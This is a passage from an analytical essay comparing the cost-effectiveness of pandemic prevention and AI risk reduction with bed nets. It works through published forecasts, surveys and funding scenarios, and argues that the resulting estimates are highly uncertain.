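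This ratio is very sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Using only the 8% figure lowers it to 1.8, and using only the 1.5% figure raises it to almost 10. Keeping the mean but using 240,000 deaths a year raises it to 28. The two percentages also have very little support. The 1.5% comes from spending $20 billion a year to prevent 30% of deaths, and the 30% is just the midpoint of the 10% and 50% that Bernstein and colleagues tried.

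Ben Stewart drew a more favourable conclusion from the same paper. Answering a forum question from freedomandutility (2023), *Papers on the cost effectiveness / ROI of pandemic preparedness interventions?*, he took it to mean that prevention saves lives about as cheaply as GiveWell's top charities, at less than a twentieth of a $107,000 value per life. He warned that the two estimates might not be equally rigorous. However, the twentieth is the programme's cost divided by the value of *all* the lives lost, so the cost per life saved is about $5,350 only if the programme prevents every death. If it prevents 30% of them, the cost is nearly $18,000 per life.

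The best objection to the factor of 4.2 is that it compares the average for pandemic prevention with a few hand-picked health programmes. Global health also includes much spending that does far less good than nets. A fairer comparison would be between nets and the best available pandemic grants. If those grants are more than 4.2 times as cost-effective as their field's average, they rank above nets. Programmes within a cause differ so widely that this condition is not hard to meet.

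It is also very hard to check, because a biosecurity funder has to identify the best grants without trials. A related criticism is that the size of an outbreak doesn't fall in proportion to spending. Catching one early can shrink it by orders of magnitude, so an average percentage per billion dollars may not describe any real strategy. This too could favour the best pandemic grants, but only if someone can tell in advance which ones would catch an outbreak in time.

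### Vaccine factories built in advance

Glennerster and colleagues modelled one measure, investing in vaccine production before a pandemic, in much more detail. It took about two years from the detection of COVID-19 to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world's people, and most of the delay came from scaling up production after the vaccines were approved. Their programme would cost $60 billion now for factories and supply chains, and $5 billion a year to keep them ready, so that the world could make enough vaccine for 70% of its population within six months. They expect a net gain of more than $500 billion compared with waiting to invest until a pandemic arrives, after allowing for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them.

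Companies are unlikely to build this capacity on their own. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while the capacity to make one more course per year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021. Governments have better reasons to act, since the United States, for example, would gain an estimated $61 billion from a programme covering only its own population, even if no other country joined in.

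By a finance ministry's standards this is an excellent investment. At the 4% discount rate the economists use, $5 billion a year for ever is worth $125 billion today, so the programme's total cost is about $185 billion at most. Adding that cost to the net gain gives the total benefit, which is roughly $3.70 per dollar spent. But those benefits value a life at $1.3 million, so a life's worth of benefit costs about $350,000, some eighty times GiveWell's figure of $4,300 for nets in Nigeria. A programme can pass a cost-benefit test comfortably and still be much less cost-effective than nets, because the test requires only that saving a life cost less than the value placed on it.

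Governments would pay for the factories, but philanthropists could fund research and advocacy to persuade them to do so, and a small grant might lead to much more government spending. Suppose $10 million raises the chance that governments adopt the programme by one percentage point. The expected net gain is $5 billion, or $500 per dollar, which is equivalent to a life's worth of benefit for $2,600. If the increase is 0.6 of a percentage point, the advocacy is as cost-effective as nets. If it is 0.1, a life's worth of benefit costs $26,000, about six times as much as with nets. A funder with a good record in policy might reasonably believe any of these increases is achievable, and Glennerster and colleagues' model of pandemics provides no evidence about which is most likely.

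### Natural and engineered pandemics

All of these estimates start from past epidemics, which were overwhelmingly natural. Engineered pandemics could be worse. Natural pathogens often face a trade-off between killing their hosts and spreading among them, but a person who set out to cause as much harm as possible might get around that trade-off. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one.

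The distinction also affects what a donor should fund. Screening DNA orders would not stop a virus that jumps from a bat to people, nor would closing wildlife farms stop one that comes from a laboratory. Protective masks and cleaner indoor air could help against both. Spare capacity to make vaccines could too if scientists can find a vaccine that works, which is less certain for a pathogen designed to evade one. For this reason, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed their $250 billion programme would cut the risk of extinction from bioweapons by only 1%, compared with 20% for smaller attacks.

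History is little help in estimating the risk from engineered pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted about one biological crime or terrorist incident a year, and most hurt nobody. They therefore tried three ways of estimating the risk of extinction.

The first model uses the conference survey, which has the advantage that participants estimated the risk of extinction directly. But they had no training in such forecasts, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes may be unusually worried about them.

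The second model starts from Gryphon Scientific's assessment of the risks of research that makes dangerous pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. The consultancy estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in such research in the US would cause a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

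Their third model again uses power laws. Earlier studies found an exponent of about 0.5 for casualties from chemical and biological terrorism. At one attack a year, the annual chance of an attack that kills more than five billion people is (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 0.000014. If one in ten such catastrophes led to extinction, the annual risk would be 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for war gives 0.5 in a million. The tail matters even more here than for natural epidemics, because with an exponent of 0.5, an eightyfold rise in the assumed maximum multiplies the average death toll by about nine. The terrorism estimate also extrapolates from attacks with perhaps a thousand casualties to one with five billion.

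Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate the cost per life-year by dividing the $250 billion by the product of the expected number of extinctions in a century, the life-years lost in each and the share of the risk removed. Counting future generations, they put the loss from one extinction at about 10^16 life-years. With the terrorism estimate, the product is 0.00014 × 10^16 × 0.01, or 14 billion life-years, which gives a cost of $18 per life-year.

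| Model | Expected extinctions per century | Cost per life-year, future generations counted | Cost per life-year, future discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Risky pathogen research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power laws for terrorism and war | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

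The highest risk estimate is 12,500 times the lowest, so the cost per life-year varies by the same factor, whereas the cost for bed nets varies about fivefold. These costs also assume that spending cuts the risk by 1%. If the cut were only 0.1%, every cost would be ten times higher.

The calculation makes prevention look worse than it should because each row charges the full $250 billion to extinction risk, although the same clinics and laboratories would also stop some ordinary pandemics. With the far future discounted, preventing deaths from those pandemics is most of the benefit in the two lower-risk models. The $500 to $1,200 per DALY from the earlier table is far below $190,000, so a donor who discounts the far future should judge the programme mainly on natural pandemics.

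### What AI adds

Millett and Snyder-Beattie admitted that models built on past data leave out what they saw as the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced bioweapons accessible to many more people. Large language models are now a leading candidate for such a technology. They outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory work also takes manual skill that people normally learn from a teacher.

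The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off.

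Access to AI models made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with access lost some confidence in AI, while those without became more convinced that it would have helped them.

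This does not prove that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

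AI developers have acted on a lower standard of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating some of its systems as "High" capability in biology, also as a precaution. These classifications are a sensible basis for safeguards, which are meant to protect against the worst plausible case. An expected-value calculation also needs the most likely size of the effect, which the classifications don't estimate.

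If AI multiplied the risk of an engineered pandemic by 1.4, the trial's central estimate, and prevention still removed the same share of that risk, the terrorism model's cost per life-year would fall from $18 to about $13. At the top of the trial's interval, it would fall to about $7. Both changes are tiny compared with the 12,500-fold gap between the 2017 risk estimates. But the trial tested beginners on separate tasks, with the materials already on site and models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against using its result as a worst-case estimate. The effect on trained scientists could be larger because they are better able to spot a model's mistakes. AI could also change how many people try, as well as how often they succeed.

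## Estimating the return on reducing AI risk

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so analysts of AI risk have even less history to draw on than analysts of engineered pandemics. They can still split the reduction in probability per dollar into three factors:

reduction in probability per dollar = probability of an AI catastrophe × share of that risk that safety work could avert × fraction of that share averted per extra dollar

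Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe this century is 5%, a large, well-run effort could avert a fifth of that risk, and the next $1 billion would achieve a twentieth of that reduction. The billion would then cut the risk by 5% × 20% × 5%, which is 0.05 percentage points, or 5 basis points. All three inputs are invented, and errors in them multiply. If each is three times too high, the true reduction is only about 0.2 basis points.

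Researchers have put far more work into the first number than into the other two.

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of a tournament held from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts on AI, other catastrophic risks or existential risk in general. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could earn money for persuading others. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Extinction included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

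The research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger sample in less depth. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers that 2,778 AI researchers gave in 2023. Each participant saw one of three questions about the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One was about future AI advances in general, another about humans' inability to control AI, and the third about the next 100 years only. The 1,321 people who answered the general question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A donor who treats every respondent as equally credible should use the mean, which is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

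Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) argues that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. But the choice of sample can change the answer. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question before the event started. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people at an invitation-only summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

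*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) contains the newest expert forecasts. Between May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert puts it at 10%. A donor who gives each scenario a 50% chance would use 6%.

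| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
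| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

These rows measure different outcomes. An AI system that took permanent control but left people alive would count under the AI researchers' definition but not the superforecasters'. A disaster that killed a billion people but was followed by a full recovery would count only under the 2026 panel's. Analysts sometimes multiply a probability from one row by a loss that belongs to another, such as the loss of all future generations.

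### Why the forecasters stayed apart

The tournament was meant to bring the two groups' views closer, but few people changed their minds. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. They had to discuss complicated questions in slow comment threads, and many lost motivation. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

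The groups also disagreed about AI itself. Many superforecasters saw the recent progress as another round of hype, and they made their final forecasts a month before ChatGPT's release. Different expectations about AI progress explain only part of the gap, though. Among participants who also answered a survey after the tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225% and experts at 2%, a ninefold difference. When asked in the survey to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that could fully replace human labour at low cost) arrives by 2070, they raised their estimates to 1% and 6%, which still left a sixfold difference over what would happen after it arrived.

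Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether even a hostile AI could kill everyone. Sceptics argued that people live on small islands and in remote jungle, that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down, and that armies would fight back. These are decent reasons to doubt that AI would cause extinction, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it would cause a permanent loss of control.

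Participants' general outlook also seems to affect their estimates. Those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which facts about AI alone would not explain. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts may have included unusually many people who were already worried.

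On the other hand, learning more about AI safety may make people more worried. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. A survey like this can't show whether learning the ideas makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to learn them.

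Events so far have not settled the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their differences directly, but the concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The most and least worried participants in the original tournament had agreed on many shorter-term indicators, so the next few years may give neither side much reason to change its estimate.

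People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% if the question asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million if it asked for odds and offered different examples. Experts and superforecasters should be less vulnerable to this, but nobody has shown how much less.

Some analysts adopt one group's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of faster science against its dangers, uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate annual risks. The annual mortality risk implied by the experts' forecasts is 18 times the one implied by the superforecasters', and the annual extinction risk is 143 times as high. Its author prefers the superforecasters' numbers, but that preference is harder to defend now that the check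 on short-range accuracy has found no overall advantage for superforecasters.

A donor who gives both groups equal credence would average the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% to get 1.7%, which is more than four times the superforecasters' estimate and over half the experts'. The experts' estimate therefore largely determines the expected value unless the donor gives it very little credence.

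### How much of the risk can anyone avert?

There is almost no direct evidence about the second factor. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which explains the model behind its donation fund, lists how much specific interventions can reduce extinction risk as one of its uncertain assumptions.

The first two factors also depend on each other. Someone might put the risk at 95% because they think controlling a superhuman AI is close to impossible, so research would avert little of it. Someone else might put it at 0.4% because they expect companies and governments to fix the problems in time, which leaves little for a donor to add. The return could be highest for someone in between, who thinks the outcome could go either way. Multiplying a pessimist's probability by an optimist's view of what research can achieve gives an estimate that neither would accept.

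An unlikely risk can still be a high priority for extra funding. Superforecasters in the tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%). But when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between existential risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share, possibly because they thought AI risk was underfunded.

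### Basis points per billion dollars

The quickest way to estimate the effect of money is to skip the separate factors and guess how many basis points of risk $1 billion would remove. In 2023, Laura Duffy did this for Rethink Priorities with twelve scenarios for a $100 million project, which covered existential risks in general over the next 120 to 180 years. She set the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the size of a success. She also set the size of a backfire as a fraction of a success. The expected reduction is:

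chance of an effect × size of a success × (chance it is good − chance it is bad × relative size of a backfire)

The table shows the calculations for three of her scenarios. She gave ranges for the size of a success and of a backfire, and the table uses averages that reproduce her results.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any effect | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that an effect is good | 55% | 90% | 90% |
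| Size of a success, per $1 billion | 2 basis points | 2 basis points | 9.2 basis points |
| Size of a backfire relative to a success | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Expected reduction per $1 billion** | **0.15 basis points** | **1.6 basis points** | **7.2 basis points** |
| Cost of one basis point | $6.8 billion | $640 million | $140 million |

The high estimate is nearly 50 times the low one. Duffy rates the low scenario "extremely plausible and conservative" and the high one as possible but not conservative. A success is equally large in the low and middle scenarios, so the tenfold gap between them comes almost entirely from different assumptions about whether the project works and whether it helps or harms, the two questions behind most arguments about AI grants.

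Other guesses are similar. Duffy cites an estimate by Eli Lifland that this kind of work saves a life in the near term for $125 to $1,250. With eight billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk means 800,000 expected deaths. If all the lives saved come from preventing extinction, Lifland's range implies a reduction of 1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. The pandemic programme in the opening example, which reduced risk by one basis point for $100 million, was at the top of that range.

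A donor can check such a guess against the estimated probability of catastrophe. The superforecasters put that probability at 0.38%, or 38 basis points. If all the money went to AI, $1 billion would remove 19% of the entire risk in the high scenario. Using the AI experts' estimate of 3%, it would remove 2.4% of the risk. The comparison is rough because Duffy's scenarios cover a longer period and include other risks, but a donor who agrees with the superforecasters should probably rule out the high scenario.

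The method's main weakness is that it takes as an input the figure it is supposed to estimate. Nobody has observed extinction risk fall by a basis point, and a new guess may seem reasonable because people are familiar with earlier guesses.

### Counting researchers

Another method starts with the people who enter the field, who are easier to observe. In a hypothetical example, a $1 million training programme has 40 graduates. Ten of them would not otherwise have gone into AI safety research, and those ten stay for four years each. The programme has produced 40 extra research-years at a cost of $25,000 each.

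That price is much too low because it leaves out the researchers' salaries and computing, which other funders have to pay for. If those cost $225,000 a year per researcher, a research-year costs $250,000 in total, ten times as much. GiveWell's figure for the Congolese nets also leaves out other funders' spending, but that was only a modest part of the cost, compared with nine-tenths here.

The analyst must then convert research-years into risk reduction. Suppose 20,000 research-years would avert 100 basis points of risk, and the next research-year does half as much good as the average one. If a research-year costs $250,000, $1 billion buys 4,000 of them and averts 10 basis points. If it costs $25,000, $1 billion buys 40,000 and averts 100 basis points, as much as the original 20,000 were assumed to avert.

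The halving is also a guess. The first 500 researchers on a problem probably achieve more than half of what 1,000 would, since they take the most promising projects. How much more depends on whether there are enough good projects and experienced supervisors for the second 500.

Counting researchers therefore improves the estimate of the third factor but not of the first two. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) used a 0.75% probability of an AI catastrophe, which he credited to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was actually 25%, and that another Samotsvety forecast Hazem cited doesn't exist. Correcting the probability would multiply the risk at stake by 33. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

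### Pricing advocacy and public communication

Respondents at the February 2026 summit named advocacy and policy among the fields most in need of extra resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, although each could pick up to three fields. Estimating the return on a policy grant requires a different calculation, which multiplies the chance that the grant changes a law by the amount of risk the law removes.

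Suppose $20 million of advocacy raises the chance of a new AI licensing law by one percentage point, and the law would reduce risk by 50 basis points. The spending then reduces risk by an expected half a basis point, or 25 basis points per $1 billion. That is more than three times the estimate in Duffy's high scenario.

But governments might act anyway. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. If advocacy mainly brings a law forward by a few years, and those years account for a fifth of the law's benefit, the estimate falls from 25 basis points per $1 billion to 5. Similarly, the grant for the Nigerian net campaign mostly pays for families to get new nets sooner.

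Funders can evaluate public communication by counting viewers or by measuring how many people change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* takes the second approach, but its results are hard to use because the median attendee already put the risk at around 50% before the event, so there was little to gain from convincing them that it is serious. Changing someone's mind, even at low cost, is also worth little if that person never votes, campaigns or works on the issue. An analyst still has to estimate how much a shift in opinion changes policy and how much that policy changes the risk.

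### What the next dollar adds to

All these estimates depend on how much others already spend. Coefficient Giving's AI grants are on course to rise from $168 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion in 2026. Smaller funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and some governments test AI models.

Any estimate of the total resources devoted to reducing AI risk depends on what the analyst counts. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is protecting its business as well as the public, and some of that work would continue even if nobody were concerned about existential risk. Counting such work makes the field look much less neglected.

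Growth on this scale can make an estimate outdated within a year or two. Suppose each doubling of annual spending removes another 5 basis points of risk. Doubling from $168 million costs $168 million, a return of about 30 basis points per $1 billion, but doubling from $1 billion returns only 5 basis points per $1 billion. Duffy's scenarios assume no diminishing returns. When she wrote, $1 billion was several years of Coefficient Giving's AI grants, and it is now about one year's.

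A shortage of talent, rather than of funding, may also be holding AI safety back, as attendees at the 2026 summit broadly agreed. If so, some of each additional dollar would go to higher pay for people already in the field. Training programmes would then look more cost-effective, and grants to hire researchers less so.

### When safety work backfires

A grant for AI safety can also increase the risk. Research that makes models more reliable also makes them more useful, so companies may earn more and develop the next model sooner. Training programmes may supply AI companies with staff. One respondent to the summit survey thought most AI safety fellowships already act as internship programmes for the labs, and considered this fine but not enough.

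The 2026 forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much risk safety work might add by speeding up AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, a gap of 800 basis points. If $1 billion of safety work makes the rapid scenario 0.1 percentage points more likely, it adds 0.8 basis points of risk. That would cancel half the benefit in Duffy's middle scenario if the same calculation applied to extinction. The estimate attributes the whole gap to speed, although worlds with rapid progress may differ from slow ones in other ways. Still, forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress raises risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

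Defenders of safety research can reply that companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models reliable, so most useful techniques would appear anyway and a grant might bring them forward by only a few weeks. That reply is persuasive for work that companies would readily pay for themselves, but it also means that a donor adds little by funding such work. The reply is stronger for research with few commercial uses, such as testing whether a model would deceive its developers.

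Policy work can also do harm. Rethink Priorities warns that a single bad intervention can damage related ones, especially in AI, where many groups are trying to influence the same governments. A badly drafted law could discredit better proposals or push development to countries with weaker rules. But governments may well regulate AI whatever donors do, and if a poor law is likely anyway, paying for expert advice could make it less harmful.

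By Duffy's formula, a project where 55% of effects are good has no expected benefit if an average backfire is 1.22 times as large as an average success. If 90% are good, the average backfire has to be nine times as large. Her ranges never make a backfire larger than a success, so her assumptions guarantee a positive expected value in every scenario. She lists this limit on backfires among the assumptions that favour existential risk work. Many donors would find it reasonable, but those who doubt that AI safety work helps at all would have reason to question it.

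Simulations do not remove the problem. In a cross-cause model that Rethink Priorities released in 2023, AI projects had a nontrivial chance of raising the risk. When the model included a long future, the average of 150,000 simulations could be positive on one run and negative on the next, and it stabilized only after billions of simulations. Even then, the result was no more reliable than the assumed chance of a backfire.

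### Dividing extinction risk between causes

A donor choosing between AI and biosecurity also needs to know how much of the total risk comes from each. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives two estimates. In March 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points from AI. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at one in six, with about ten percentage points from AI. AI accounts for about 60% of the risk in both estimates, although their totals differ more than threefold.

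Agreement on AI's share can hide disagreement about everything else. The table compares Ord's guesses with the superforecasters' medians from the tournament.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | about 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| AI's share of these three | 82% | 76% |

Suppose an AI programme and a biosecurity programme cost the same, and each reduces the risk it targets by 1%. The AI programme would remove about three times as much risk on Ord's figures and 38 times as much on the superforecasters'. If the biosecurity programme instead reduced its target risk by 10%, it would remove more risk than the AI programme on Ord's figures, but the AI programme would still remove about four times as much on the superforecasters'. To choose between the programmes, a donor therefore needs to estimate how much each would reduce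 its target risk, as well as AI's share of the risk.

Some disasters fall under more than one cause area. If a terrorist uses an AI model to design a pathogen, one forecaster may call the result an AI catastrophe and another a pandemic. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert attributed 67% of global catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every kind of disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave low shares considered the other dangers substantial in their own right.

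This matters most for biosecurity. Suppose pandemics that don't involve AI carry a 1% risk of extinction and AI-assisted pandemics another 1%. A programme of masks and clean indoor air that removes 1% of each risk would lower the total by 2 basis points. Counting AI-assisted pandemics only as AI risk would cut the programme's estimated benefit to 1 basis point, and might add the other to the estimated benefit of AI safety grants. Rethink Priorities calls the division between AI, biological and nuclear risks "genuinely uncertain" and says that small changes in it can move significant portions of its recommended budget.

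An analyst can avoid some of this by listing the routes to catastrophe and estimating how much each grant reduces the risk from each route, regardless of the grant's cause area. AI-assisted pandemics then appear once, and both the masks and the tests of AI models can receive credit for making them less likely. The analyst still has to estimate how likely each route is, and forecasters have given far fewer estimates for specific routes than for AI as a whole.

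## The ranking when only people alive today count

In the opening example, counting future generations put the risk programme far ahead of the health programme. On a person-affecting view, the absence of those generations is not in itself a loss, so extinction would be terrible only because of the people it killed. Some advocates of catastrophe work reply that eight billion deaths are enough to justify the work. Whether they are right depends on how much risk $1 billion would have to remove to match the good done by $1 billion spent on health.

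### The break-even point

GiveWell estimates that its grants to top charities in 2022–2024 saved lives at an average cost of $3,500 to $5,500, depending on the charity. The newer estimate of $4,300 for nets in Nigeria is near the middle of that range. In 2025, GiveWell directed a total of $427 million to programmes that it expects to save 86,000 lives. That is about one life per $5,000, even though some of the grants had aims other than preventing deaths.

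At $4,300 per life, $1 billion saves about 233,000 people. With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the chance of everyone's death by one basis point saves an expected 820,000. Spending $1 billion on risk reduction therefore breaks even if it cuts that chance by 0.28 basis points (233,000 ÷ 820,000). The break-even reduction is 0.24 basis points at $5,000 per life and 0.11 at $10,800, the rough cost for a programme that only just meets GiveWell's bar. For a disaster that would kill one person in ten, the break-even reductions are ten times as large.

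Counting lives slightly undervalues health programmes, because they mostly save young children. The people saved by the Nigerian nets gain about 52 healthy years each, so $1 billion buys about 12 million years. The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left, so 328 billion years would be lost if everyone died. Measured in years, the break-even point therefore rises to 0.37 basis points.

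That assumes the catastrophe happens now. Suppose the number of today's people still living falls linearly to zero over 80 years, which gives them the same average of 40 more years. A catastrophe in 20 years would then take 22.5 years of life per person alive today, and one in 40 years would take 10. If the risk is spread evenly over a century, the average loss is less than 11 years, and the break-even point rises to about 1.4 basis points.

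Only some person-affecting views have this consequence. Presentists count only people who exist now. Other person-affecting views also count anyone whose existence doesn't depend on the choice at hand, and most people born in 2050 will exist whether or not a catastrophe kills them in 2090. On these views, a late catastrophe is about as bad as an early one, so the break-even point stays near 0.37.

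### Against the published estimates

The table compares these thresholds with estimates from the earlier sections. Above 1, the risk programme does more good than nets.

| Estimate | Basis points per $1 billion | Relative to nets, catastrophe now | Relative to nets, risk spread over a century, presentist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy, low scenario | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Duffy, middle scenario | 1.6 | 4 | 1.2 |
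| Duffy, high scenario | 7.2 | 20 | 5 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest risk estimate | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

Duffy's scenarios cover more than a century, so even the last column slightly overstates their cost-effectiveness. A figure closer to the middle column is more appropriate for someone who expects the danger to come from AI within the next twenty years. Lifland's range of $125 to $1,250 per life is more favourable still, at 3 to 34 times the cost-effectiveness of nets.

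The pandemic row is so low because Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that their programme would barely reduce the extinction risk from bioweapons. The programme was also less cost-effective than nets when judged by its effect on ordinary pandemics, though the best pandemic grants could still be more cost-effective than nets.

Some effective altruists conclude that reducing catastrophic risk is probably more cost-effective than global health work, even when only people alive today count. The more careful among them warn that the advantage is at most one or two orders of magnitude, so a fairly ordinary mistake about the cost of reducing risk could reverse the ranking. Lobbying for more health aid might also be more cost-effective than bed nets, which could close the gap.

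Diminishing returns could also close the gap. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities at a price of $234 billion. With 8.2 billion people and $4,300 per life saved, that break-even price is now about $350 billion. The essay suggests that the first percentage point might cost $10 billion, making it about 20 times as cost-effective as those charities. The next might cost over $100 billion, making it less than twice as cost-effective as they are. When the essay appeared, the field's top priorities received less than $300 million a year. Coefficient Giving's AI grants alone now exceed that, so the cheapest risk reductions may already be funded.

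Gregory Lewis reached a much less favourable estimate in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century and 7.6 billion people with 32.5 years left each, or 247 billion life-years at stake. He took the effect of spending from Millett and Snyder-Beattie. If their $250 billion removes a hundredth of that 1% risk, it saves an expected 24.7 million life-years at about $10,000 each. Lewis's own simulation gave a mean of $9,200 per life-year. He thought existential risk reduction was unlikely to be the best buy on a person-affecting view, though still better than extra healthcare in rich countries.

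Lewis's cost per year of life is about a hundred times that of bednets. His inputs imply that $1 billion reduces risk by 0.004 basis points, far less than even in Duffy's low scenario. He and Duffy don't disagree much about ethics here. For a donor who cares only about people alive today, the ranking depends on how much it costs to reduce risk.

### What a government should pay

Like the vaccine factories, a government programme can pass a cost-benefit test without being more cost-effective than bed nets, even if the test counts only benefits to the government's own citizens. Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that, by this standard, the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes.

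They count only events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which gives a 17% risk over the next century, or 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They claim it would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion.

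| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death (at least 5 in 9 people die) | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | $646 billion |

The $7 million figure is the lowest that the US Department of Transportation uses. It comes from studies of how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or how much extra pay they demand to accept a slightly higher risk. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. The benefit to them is worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley think that a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. If we assume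 that reduction, value each life at the Department's main figure of $11.8 million and use a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

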